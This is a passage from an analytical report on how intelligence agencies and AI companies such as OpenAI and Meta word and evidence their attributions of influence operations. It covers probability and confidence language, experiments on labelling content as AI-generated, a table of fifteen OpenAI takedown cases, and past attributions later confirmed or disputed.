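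An agency that calls Iranian involvement "unlikely" is in effect advising its readers to disregard Iran. If Iran turns out to be responsible, the agency will probably look worse than if it had said 20%. One in five of a well-calibrated agency's 20% claims should come true, but readers in these experiments made little allowance for that. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for whether the implied advice had proved right, how far the forecast was from the outcome no longer predicted how credible readers found the adviser.

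Most public attributions make a positive claim, that a country probably was responsible, and the experiments found no advantage in using words for such claims. Investors also learn within a year whether the shares rose, but readers of an attribution often never learn who was behind the campaign, so the accuser's reputation may depend more on whether people like the accusation.

Analysts tend to prefer words to numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts thought it hard to calculate a number for a one-off event and worried that a number would mislead. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that people often defend vague wording by arguing that precision could bias analysts or decision makers, a claim researchers have rarely tested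 rigorously.

From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit wrote a score out of ten beside each probability term, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, who cite the unit manager's account, staff resisted at first, got used to it, and paid more attention to their judgments as a result. The manager had promoted the idea, so he was not a neutral source, but the unit kept using the scores for eight years.

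### Confidence levels

Readers mistake confidence levels for probabilities. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 people. The first included 41 intelligence analysts.

In the experiments, the stated confidence level shifted readers' probability estimates more than it changed the range around them. Both analysts and lay readers made this mistake. Readers who kept probability and confidence apart would hold the same estimate for a "likely" claim, say 70%, whatever the confidence level. "High confidence" would narrow the range around that estimate, perhaps to 65–75%, and "low confidence" would widen it, perhaps to 50–90%.

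Smith and colleagues' conversion table may therefore be close to how many readers understand confidence levels, despite its errors. In the 2016 election assessment, the public may also have taken the National Security Agency's "moderate confidence" that Putin aspired to help Trump to mean a lower probability than the CIA's "high confidence", whether or not the agencies meant that.

The same experiments measured how consistently people translate probability words into numbers. Irwin and Mandel asked participants for their best estimate and their lower and upper bounds at different moments, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay readers gave contradictory answers, such as a best estimate above their own upper bound. Most participants in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most lay readers also preferred to receive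 numbers, while the analysts were split about evenly.

Confidence does affect decisions if analysts explain what it consists of. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argue that the single label mixes three things:

- how much reliable evidence supports the judgment;
- how far reasonable analysts disagree about it;
- how much it could change with further investigation.

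The researchers tested this on 223 military officers and civilian security officials at the National War College in Washington. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60% or 75%. Participants also read whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their minds. The researchers varied all four details at random.

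Probability, disagreement and openness to change each affected whether officials supported action. The effect of the amount of evidence on support fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the amount of evidence did affect how hard officials thought it would be to defend the action in public.

The officials also used the information sensibly. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision makers should gather more information before choosing.

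| | Analysts disagree | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Further study could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| Further study would not change it much | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Officials wanted to wait when they could learn more by waiting, whether or not the analysts agreed. When waiting wouldn't help, they were more willing to act, but mainly if the analysts agreed. The label "moderate confidence" alone would not have indicated whether waiting would help or whether the analysts agreed.

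Ordinary readers can make these distinctions too. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three points. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. Neither experiment tested the labels "high", "moderate" and "low", so the comparison with the official wording is an inference. The scenarios also required a decision about force, whereas someone who reads that a network of fake accounts was probably Iranian usually has nothing to decide and may pay less attention.

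Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe a real decision that depended on analysts' confidence. In 2007 American intelligence found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled telling President Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts such a programme needs, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

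The National Intelligence University paper on confidence levels argued that an analyst with poor evidence has no reason to be almost certain. Hayden was nearly in that position. He was certain because the building had no other plausible purpose, but he had low confidence because there was no direct evidence. Attributions can combine certainty and low confidence in the same way when only one government seems to have had a motive and nobody has found a document or a payment. Unlike Hayden's listener, the reader of a published report can't ask what the writer meant.

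Numerical estimates also helped President Obama before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, when he asked his advisers for the probability that bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that his experience with Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. If both men had said "likely", Obama might not have asked.

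### Attributions to states and AI labels

Readers' reactions to an attribution also depend on which party the interference was meant to help. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, 2020) reports survey experiments on how Americans react to news that a foreign country has interfered in an election. People condemned the interference more, lost more faith in democracy and were more willing to retaliate when the foreign power had sided with the party they opposed. Even mild forms, short of hacking or spreading lies, divided people along party lines. Better wording would not remove this disagreement, because people differ in how they judge the interference as well as in how likely they think it is.

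However, being angry about interference is different from believing an attribution. A supporter of the winning candidate may doubt that Russia helped, or may accept it and not mind much. Whoever publishes the attribution needs to respond to these reactions differently, because better evidence might persuade the doubter but would not make the other supporter mind more.

Experiments on claims that AI made the content have mostly tested labels on individual items. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline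 as false.

Altay and Gilardi traced this to participants' mistaken assumption that an "AI-generated" headline was written entirely by a machine, with no human supervision. Few influence operations work like that. Staff researched much of what Dark Clark's institute published, and a person may have drafted the Rudnev article before ChatGPT edited it. A reader who sees either described as "AI-generated" will probably assume a bot produced it and underestimate how many people the operation employed.

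Labeling a text as AI-written does not necessarily make it less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, even though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

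The two results on accuracy seem to conflict, perhaps because the texts were different. A bare headline gives readers little to go on except its source, whereas a message that argues for a policy gives them reasons they can judge for themselves. Propaganda comes in both forms, and on this evidence an AI label might do more against a one-line false story than against a well-argued article on a sham institute's website.

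Neither experiment told participants that a foreign government was behind the text, though takedown reports usually include this. Participants also saw the label together with the text. In practice, a report may expose a fake story months after people read it, when they have had time to absorb it, and many of them will never see the report.

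## What takedown reports claim

Many of the attributions the public sees come from takedown reports, which AI companies and platforms publish about accounts they have removed or banned. OpenAI's reports are the easiest to compare because most follow the same pattern, describing who the operators were, how they behaved, what they generated and what effect it had. The table below covers OpenAI's reports from June 2025, October 2025, February 2026, June 2026 and August 2026. Together they describe 15 influence operations, along with scams and hacking campaigns that the table leaves out.

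### Fifteen operations in OpenAI's reports

The second column shows where OpenAI found ChatGPT's output in public. Words in quotation marks are OpenAI's own.

| Operation | ChatGPT output found on | Origin | Employer or sponsor | Main evidence disclosed about the operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review (June 2025) | TikTok, X | "Likely China-origin" | One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department; unverified | Chinese prompts; a performance review that matched the accounts' behaviour |
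| High Five (June 2025) | TikTok, Facebook | "Philippines-origin" | "connected to Comm&Sense Inc", a marketing company | Sales pitches for the operation; no stated basis for the link to the company |
| VAGue Focus (June 2025) | X | "Likely China-origin" | None named | Chinese prompts; activity in mainland working hours; stray Chinese text on a website |
| Helgoland Bite (June 2025) | Telegram, X | "appeared to originate from Russia" | None named | Russian messages about posting times and payments |
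| Uncle Spam (June 2025) | X, Bluesky | "China-origin" | None named | A lead from Meta about a network it had exposed in 2022 |
| Storm-2035 (June 2025) | X | "likely Iranian-linked" | None named | Persian prompts; a link to accounts banned in 2024 |
| Stop News (October 2025) | Websites, X, YouTube | "originated in Russia" | "consistent with" a marketing company | The same fake news outlets as in 2024; Russian source texts; advertisements for Russian businesses |
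| Nine—emdash Line (October 2025) | X, Instagram, TikTok | "potentially affiliated" with an operation from China | None named | Resemblance to an older Chinese network, without technical links |
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Facebook, Instagram, news sites | "very likely" Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay; "likely" Argentina and Kazakhstan | Pakistani part "connected to a for-hire actor" | Locations of Facebook page managers; instructions to staff |
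| No Bell (February 2026) | Facebook, African news sites | "likely originated in Russia" | None named | Russian instructions from a manager; page locations; a lead from Meta |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | X, Telegram | Some accounts "likely originated in Russia" | "linked to" Rybar | Output on Rybar's own channels; business plans drawn up for Rybar |
| Cyber special operations (February 2026) | Nowhere | No separate statement | "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement" | Status reports that matched real hashtags and websites |
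| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | X | "likely originated in China" | "likely" a private company with provincial government clients | Simplified Chinese prompts; VPNs; work reports |
| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | X | "likely originated in China" | Not established | Simplified Chinese prompts; VPNs; police vocabulary |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | X, Telegram, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack | "very likely originated in Russia" | None named | Russian prompts; VPNs; instructions to hide Russian traces |

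OpenAI had the logs in all 15 cases, so the claim that the operators used ChatGPT is the best supported in the table. In 14 cases it also found the output online. In the other, the Chinese law-enforcement case, the user had ChatGPT polish reports about a campaign whose public posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

The claims about origin are harder to interpret because none of the five reports defines its hedging words or gives them numbers. Seven claims use "likely", two use "very likely", and the rest use other wording or no hedge at all. In the June 2025 summary, OpenAI described its cases as "likely" Chinese, "apparently" from the Philippines and "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. In the chapter on Storm-2035, the Iranian operation, it used "likely" instead. The American intelligence scale defines "likely" as 55–80% but has no range for "potentially", since almost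 anything is potentially true.

If OpenAI used "likely" as American analysts do, one to three of the seven "likely" origins should turn out to be wrong. If it meant 95%, probably none would. Readers cannot tell what probability OpenAI had in mind, so they cannot check its calibration.

The strength of the wording also doesn't match the strength of the published evidence. For the Burke Institute, OpenAI disclosed Russian prompts, VPNs and instructions to hide Russian traces, and wrote "very likely". For Uncle Spam, which posted on both sides of American political arguments, it wrote "China-origin" without a hedge, though the published case for China rests mostly on Meta's earlier work. OpenAI may have had account data that justified the firmer wording, but a reader with only the report would find the Burke Institute attribution better supported.

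OpenAI tended to say more about sponsors when the operators had used ChatGPT for their own paperwork. In ten of the 15 cases, they had used it for work reports, sales pitches, instructions or messages to colleagues. OpenAI said something about an employer or client in seven of those ten cases, counting those where it only reported a user's unverified claim, and in one of the other five. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference makes sense because tweets seldom mention who is paying for them.

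Only two cases include a claim that operators worked for a government. In one, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was carrying out a strategy of "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. In the other, the data centre case, OpenAI thought a private company was probably working for provincial governments. Several of the other operations looked like commercial work.

OpenAI's attribution of High Five to Comm&Sense is the most specific in the table and the least explained. OpenAI banned accounts that wrote thousands of short comments, most of them praising President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines or attacking Vice-President Sara Duterte. The accounts also wrote advertising copy and pitches to clients, which is good evidence that a public relations firm ran them. But many firms could have written those pitches, and OpenAI did not publish what connected the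 accounts to Comm&Sense. It also did not name the client.

### The "Tech and Tariffs" case

The operators in this case had ChatGPT write short comments and draw cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They told it to show President Trump in the cartoons, but not Xi Jinping or any Chinese imagery. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and used VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from China. Together, these are reasonable grounds for saying the operation "likely originated in China", although emigrants also write in Simplified Chinese and many people use VPNs.

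OpenAI then looked for signs of who employed them. The users repeatedly asked for assessments of the risk that public opinion posed after protests, school-bullying incidents, police incidents and traffic enforcement. They also asked about crowd movements in Shanghai and about petitioning, the practice of taking complaints to higher authorities. OpenAI considered this vocabulary consistent with people in China's public security system, which includes the police. One user wanted a design for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send warnings. A user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The phrase is strong evidence that the accounts worked together but little evidence of who employed the user.

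The police vocabulary is good evidence that the operators were not lone patriotic volunteers, who would have no reason to assess the risks of traffic enforcement. It is much weaker evidence that they were police officers, because a company selling monitoring services to the police would need the same words. Suppose 80% of police units running such accounts would leave traces like these, along with 60% of police contractors and 1% of volunteers. The likelihood ratio for a police unit would be 80 against a volunteer but only 1.3 against a contractor. A contractor is a realistic alternative, since OpenAI thought a private company with government clients had run the data centre campaign described in the same report.

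OpenAI wrote that the accounts were "likely supporting activities aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and that it could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation. That caveat is fair, but "aligned with" is a very weak claim because it would also be true of a volunteer. On Smith and colleagues' four grades of precision, the case reaches only the first, because it identifies a territory but not an organisation.

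OpenAI also connected these accounts with a second group on X, whose members falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. It had no logs for the second group, so it relied on what the accounts did in public:

- Accounts in the second group reposted a ChatGPT-written post from the first, about American agencies hacking mobile networks.
- Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.
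- Every account that quoted that post looked fake. All dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of the same network. That is plausible, but the evidence could also fit two customers of one seller of fake engagement. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reported in July 2026 that the Digital Forensic Research Lab had found two independent operations working on the same Facebook pages, so overlap alone doesn't prove a common operator. An account in the network had shared images of President Marcos that Nine—emdash Line accounts had also used, but OpenAI called this overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

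In this case OpenAI was both the investigator and a target. It was well placed to know whether the data leak had happened, and it called the allegations "entirely false". But it had an interest in presenting complaints about ChatGPT as foreign propaganda. It had a similar conflict of interest in the data centre case, because it needs data centres and the campaign criticised them. OpenAI acknowledged that the American debate was legitimate and that neither campaign had gained much genuine engagement. Still, a reader who remembers only the title, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, might suspect that ordinary people who complain about their electricity bills are part of a foreign campaign.

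OpenAI's account of the motive most needs outside checking. It compared the attack on its reputation with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant had investigated. It also noted that the campaign followed a party meeting that made AI a priority, and came as Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The timing fits a government campaign, but it is weak evidence because so many Chinese operations would have taken place around those events. X suspended the accounts without input from OpenAI, which supports the judgment that they were fake, but not the judgment about who was behind them.

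### How hedges disappear

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Burke Institute uses the words "very likely" once in connection with Russia. The table shows how the claim appears there, in the rest of the report, and in two news articles.

| Place | Wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's section on the operators | "very likely originated in Russia" |
| OpenAI's introduction | "originating in Russia" |
| OpenAI's later discussion | "the operators in Russia" |
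| OpenAI's title | "from Russia" |
| Security Affairs, headline | "Russian ChatGPT accounts" |
| TechRadar, headline | "a malicious Russian plan" |
| TechRadar, summary | "believed to be of Russian origin" |

The wording of Paganini (2026), *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, on the website Security Affairs, could have come straight from OpenAI's title. A journalist who read only that title and the introduction would not have known that OpenAI had hedged its claim about Russia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* kept some doubt in its summary, but the phrase "believed to be" leaves out who believes it and how firmly. Its full headline also placed the misinformation "on ChatGPT", although the operators had used ChatGPT to write posts for other platforms.

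If "very likely" means 90%, leaving it out of a headline makes little difference to any one story, but on average one in ten such headlines would be false, and its readers would have had no warning.

OpenAI sometimes hedges an attribution in a report's summary but not in the detailed chapter. In the October 2025 report, it described Stop News as "likely" from Russia in the summary but wrote in the chapter that the activity "originated in Russia". In the June 2025 report, it used "apparently" for High Five in the summary and no hedge in the chapter. This looks more like inconsistent editing than a deliberate attempt to make the headlines stronger, but a reader who wants to know how sure OpenAI is has to read both.

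Claims about who sponsored an operation can also become firmer as a story spreads. For example, Dubrovsky's standfirst on the October 2026 report attributed Dark Clark to Russia's special services. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) had a firm headline, but its text kept OpenAI's view that the Iranian activity "appeared consistent with" a commercial operator OpenAI could not identify.

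Lack of space doesn't explain the missing hedges well. Lautman fitted both "possible" and "reportedly" into one headline about Dark Clark. OpenAI gave the Fish Food chapter the subheading "Likely Russia-origin content farm" in February 2026, so it could have added a one-word hedge to its August title.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI does use a defined scale for how far an operation spread, the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo, the first named author of OpenAI's 2025 reports, published it in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The table gives the categories roughly as OpenAI applies them.

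| Category | How far the operation spread | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with little or no sign that real users spread it | Storm-2035, Tech and Tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms, with little or no sign that real users spread it | High Five, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite, Uncle Spam, Stop News, Nine—emdash Line |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some genuine audience | Sneer Review (provisionally), Fish Food, Burke Institute |
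| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Trolling Stone, No Bell |
| 5 | A prominent public figure responds to it or repeats it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

OpenAI didn't give separate ratings to the data centre campaign or the Chinese law-enforcement case.

The scale measures the kind of place a story reached, not how many people saw it or whether it changed their minds. Rybar has a large following, and one tweet from Fish Food got over 150,000 views, but Fish Food was rated Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but it reached Category 4 because Argentine news sites published some of its articles.

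A rating is also weak evidence of what AI contributed. ChatGPT wrote the Fish Food tweets in one batch, from one prompt. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed, with 57 views, came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but they were similar enough to make this conclusion reasonable.

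Ratings can also depend on evidence that later turns out to be weak. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have set up "information partnerships" with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 and explained why. The Trolling Stone case is open to the same doubt, because OpenAI could not confirm how the articles got onto the Argentine sites.

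Fake engagement causes a similar problem. The Sneer Review operation posted a false video about the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch on TikTok. The video displayed 199 comments, and OpenAI found that the operators had generated 220. OpenAI therefore placed the operation at the low end of Category 3, provided that the likes and views were real.

Dark Clark has the highest rating, and Bot Mutiny describes it as the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. The rating depends on a chain of events. The operators claimed in internal reports that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, a Polish outlet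 covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entry.

The press coverage supports the later steps, but the claim that the operators caused the school event comes from their own reports. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other things they had not done. This claim is more believable because it includes a specific method (a fake email address) and fits at least one real event. Still, a Category 5 rating is no more reliable than the attribution it is based on.

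### How other companies report

Meta usually attributes networks to people rather than institutions. In 2023 it linked Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of spam-like accounts, to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". OpenAI used almost the same phrase for one of its users in February 2026, and found that the user's prompts led to a website it had already connected with Spamouflage. The phrase leaves open whether the individuals acted under orders. In its 2026 report on influence networks, Meta was just as careful about the network of automated accounts linked to Israel, which it judged was probably for hire.

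Microsoft is the only one of these companies known to have published definitions for its confidence levels. Google's quarterly bulletins on influence operations were much shorter in 2025. A typical entry gave the number of YouTube channels that Google had closed, the country it linked them to and the topics they covered, but not the evidence, so readers can't assess the cases.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a case about a service that operated like a company and used its model Claude to run political accounts for several clients. Anthropic thought the messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that a state was involved. OpenAI later found that the same actor was behind an operation called "A2Z", which it had banned in 2024. Neither company could have made that connection from its own logs alone, which is a good reason to publish enough detail for others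 to use.

The format of the reports has changed too. OpenAI's reports of June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 each collected many cases of different kinds. Those of June, August and October 2026 each covered one or two influence operations. The two 2025 reports named their investigators, while the August 2026 report lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Meta's 2023 reports each covered a quarter, and its latest covers half a year. Longer gaps between reports give operators more time before the public hears about them, although a company can still warn its partners privately.

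OpenAI published the Dark Clark report on 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the American midterm elections. The Russian half concerned Latin America. The Iranian half mainly concerned the war between the United States and Iran, and to a lesser degree American politics. The report's limited coverage of American politics is weak evidence about interference in the midterms, because OpenAI can report only what its investigators have found on its own service. The American government units that used to publish updates on election propaganda had also closed or shrunk in 2025.

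### Operations the reports miss

Operators who run their own models, as CopyCop's apparently do, don't appear in OpenAI's reports unless they also use ChatGPT. Some of the Chinese teams behind the "cyber special operations" seem to run their own models too. According to status reports that a user polished with ChatGPT, one province had 300 operators, and one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms.

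OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and the user may have exaggerated for superiors. But it did find a rare hashtag from the reports in use online, along with traces of a false death notice for the dissident Jie Lijian that matched the user's description. The operation was evidently real, but OpenAI learned of it only because one person wanted help writing the reports, and the case would otherwise be missing from the table.

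Dark Clark came to light in much the same way. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, and that "it helped get them caught". Such carelessness is therefore probably less common than the ten operations with paperwork in the logs suggest. More careful operators may use ChatGPT only for translation and other innocuous tasks, which OpenAI finds hard to tell from ordinary use.

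Operators can also read the reports. After OpenAI exposed Storm-2035 in 2024, the Iranian operators returned and seemed to keep their activities more separate. OpenAI found their new comments only on X, whereas the earlier activity had covered X, Instagram and websites. Other operators may have switched to another model. If the number of reported operations falls next year, there could be fewer operations, or more of them could have switched models.

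The companies' choices also shape the list. Seven of the 15 operations in the table came from China, or probably did, and five came from Russia. OpenAI blocks both countries, so users there need VPNs, which may make them stand out. It also says its mission includes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". Two of the 15 investigations began with leads from Meta, so what one company looks for can influence what another finds. None of the 15 operations came from Israel or the United States, although Meta and Citizen Lab have linked operations to Israel, and an American advertising firm runs the Hanover Institute.

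An analyst who takes her starting odds from takedown reports also takes on their selection bias. Suppose two countries each run 50 operations. Operators in the first use ChatGPT in 30 of them, and operators in the second use it in only 10 because most run their own models. If OpenAI catches half of the operations that use its service, its reports will include 15 from the first country and 5 from the second. The analyst would start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the first country, when the correct odds for an unknown operation are even.

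## How often public attributions have proved right

Analysts could get better starting odds from takedown reports if someone had counted how many of the reports' claims proved true. Such a count requires evidence that surfaces later, mainly indictments, sanctions notices, leaked documents, admissions and court rulings.

The kinds of evidence that can confirm an attribution differ a lot in strength. American prosecutors who charge officials in Moscow or Beijing seldom have to prove the case, because the defendants rarely appear in court. A sanctions notice usually gives a government's conclusion without its evidence. A leaked contract can name the client, but it may be forged. An admission is strong evidence if it embarrasses the person making it and weak evidence if a contractor is boasting. A court tests evidence properly, but only against the people on trial. In the Serbian case that VSquare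 reported, the verdicts blamed Russian intelligence, but the defendants were three Serbian men and no Russian official had to answer the accusation.

### Attributions that later evidence supported

Meta's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (2022) described a Russian network, known as Doppelganger, that promoted over 60 websites imitating European news outlets. The report named no operator at first, but on 15 December 2022 Meta added that it had linked the network to two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency.

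The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, but it may have relied partly on Meta's finding. Better evidence came in September 2024, when the Justice Department seized 32 internet domains and published an affidavit describing the operators' own meeting notes and project proposals. The affidavit alleged that the companies worked under the "direction and control" of Russia's Presidential Administration, in particular its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The same month, Laine and Morozova (2024) and other European journalists published stories based on a large leak of the agency's files. According to RFE/RL, an anonymous source told reporters that the agency had been hacked.

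Some of the same records appear in both the affidavit and the leak, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations. Better evidence that the files are genuine comes from the separate 2026 leak, in which gnidaproject found a list of questions from Sofia Zakharova, the official in Putin's office, for the men who ran the two companies. She wanted to know how a foreign intelligence agency had so easily extracted "all of the company's classified information". If the 2024 files were fake, she would have had no breach to investigate, so someone would have had to forge the 2026 leak as well.

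Meta was therefore almost certainly right about the companies. It had not claimed that the Kremlin directed them, and the evidence that the Kremlin did so came from documents Meta did not have.

*Spamouflage.* In August 2023 Meta linked this Chinese network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". That April, American prosecutors had charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass critics abroad. The charges may not independently confirm Meta's attribution, because Meta's investigators could have read them before publishing. No trial has tested the charges.

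Better evidence came in February 2026, when OpenAI found a link to Spamouflage in the ChatGPT logs of a user connected with Chinese law enforcement. Neither Meta nor the prosecutors had those logs.

Meta (2022) reported in November that it had removed 39 Facebook accounts, 26 Instagram accounts and 16 pages aimed at countries from Algeria to Kyrgyzstan. Its investigation had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". Meta is an American company with little to gain from embarrassing the Pentagon, so its claim is more believable than a similar claim about a foreign rival would be.

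The closest thing to an admission came in June 2024, when Reuters reported that a senior defence official had acknowledged a secret military propaganda campaign against Chinese vaccines. The campaign began in the Philippines and spread to Central Asia and the Middle East. This only partly confirms Meta's attribution, because it shows that the military ran covert accounts in some of the same regions but doesn't identify the accounts Meta removed.

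*An Israeli campaign about Gaza.* In spring 2024 researchers documented suspicious X accounts that sent American politicians messages attacking UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. According to DFRLab's *a look back at 2024* (2025), Meta and OpenAI traced the accounts to an Israeli communications firm, and the New York Times then identified the Israeli government as the client by uncovering its payments to the firm.

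In May 2024, Recorded Future (2024) attributed the CopyCop network to Russian influence operations. It cited infrastructure partly located in Russia, known Russian actors spreading the articles, and methods resembling Doppelganger's. John Mark Dougan had denied that his sites belonged to a Russian operation. That December, the US Treasury Department stated in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* that the GRU had directed and paid a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, to produce disinformation with generative AI. It said GRU money had helped maintain at least 100 websites, build a server for the AI tools and rent the apartment that housed the server.

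The Treasury published no documents and did not name CopyCop or Dougan. gnidaproject thinks Dougan was almost certainly one of the "U.S.-based facilitators" mentioned in the announcement, although he lives in Russia. The connection is still likely, because the Washington Post had reported in October 2024 that Dougan and the Center worked under a GRU officer.

The 2026 leak makes the sponsor harder to identify. It includes a report on a campaign about Zelensky's supposed corruption. Gnidaproject says the Storm-1516 team wrote the report and Zakharova then sent it to a contact who was probably connected to the GRU. RFE/RL, which also had access to the leak, attributes what appears to be the same report, on the Dubai apartment hoax, to the Social Design Agency. Because the report was found in a shared chat system, it is clearer who passed it on than who wrote it. The leak therefore supports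 state involvement but does not establish which part of the state, or which contractor, was responsible.

### Errors and disputes

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard that followed 600 Twitter accounts to show which topics Russian influence efforts were promoting. Reuters (2017) described it as tracking "Russian-supported propaganda". Journalists and politicians cited it for years as evidence that "Russian bots" were pushing various hashtags.

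In January 2018 Yoel Roth, of Twitter's trust and safety team, complained in an email that the Hamilton 68 dashboard was wrongly labelling "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. New Kontinent's *Elon Musk says 'shame on MSNBC' for pushing misleading Russian bots narratives* quotes the email. Twitter's executives discussed a public rebuke but kept quiet, and the criticism came out only in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi obtained the company's internal documents. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, he called the dashboard one of the great media frauds.

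The Alliance replied, in a fact sheet quoted by The Washington Times (2023), that its method "never claimed this network represented 'Russian bots'". That is true. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* warned that Russia did not directly control all the accounts, and one of the three groups it sampled came from openly pro-Russian users. But if a good part of the list consisted of ordinary conservatives, a popular conservative topic would show up as a Russian one, and outsiders could not check because the list was secret. "Fraud" is too strong for a project that published that warning, but people who relied on the dashboard to say what Russia was promoting often had very little evidence.

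In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a sudden rise on TikTok. The president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign resembling Russian operations in neighbouring countries. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.

Coordination is the better-supported claim. DFRLab also found a well-organised Telegram campaign behind the TikTok surge. But later in December the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival whose paid videos seem to have helped Georgescu. Russia could have run other parts of the effort, and Romanian prosecutors later blamed it for a wider hybrid campaign. The annulment doesn't settle who ran the accounts, because the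 judges only had to rule on whether the election had been fair and lawful.

Some real photographs have been wrongly called AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although many other people had filmed the same crowd. In 2023, 404 Media reported on a photograph of a burned body that Israel had published after the Hamas attack that October. A free online detector had labelled it AI-generated, and people shared the result as proof of a hoax, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign of AI generation. Neither claim came from an AI company with logs to check.

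Most of these cases tell us about sponsors and little about AI.

| Case | Delay before the later evidence | Result | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | 21 months | Companies confirmed; strong evidence of Kremlin direction | Some advertisements; not part of Meta's 2022 claim |
| Spamouflage | 30 months | Link to Chinese police supported | Not part of Meta's 2023 claim |
| US military network | 19 months | Partly supported | Some fake profile pictures |
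| Israeli firm | About a week | Contractor supported, client found | The firm used OpenAI's models |
| CopyCop | 7 months | Russian state role supported, exact sponsor unsettled | Central; the Treasury also described AI use |
| Hamilton 68 | Over 5 years | Popular reading wrong | None |
| Romania | Weeks | Sponsor disputed | The court mentioned AI, but the dispute is about the sponsor |
| Detroit photograph | Days | Wrong | The whole claim |

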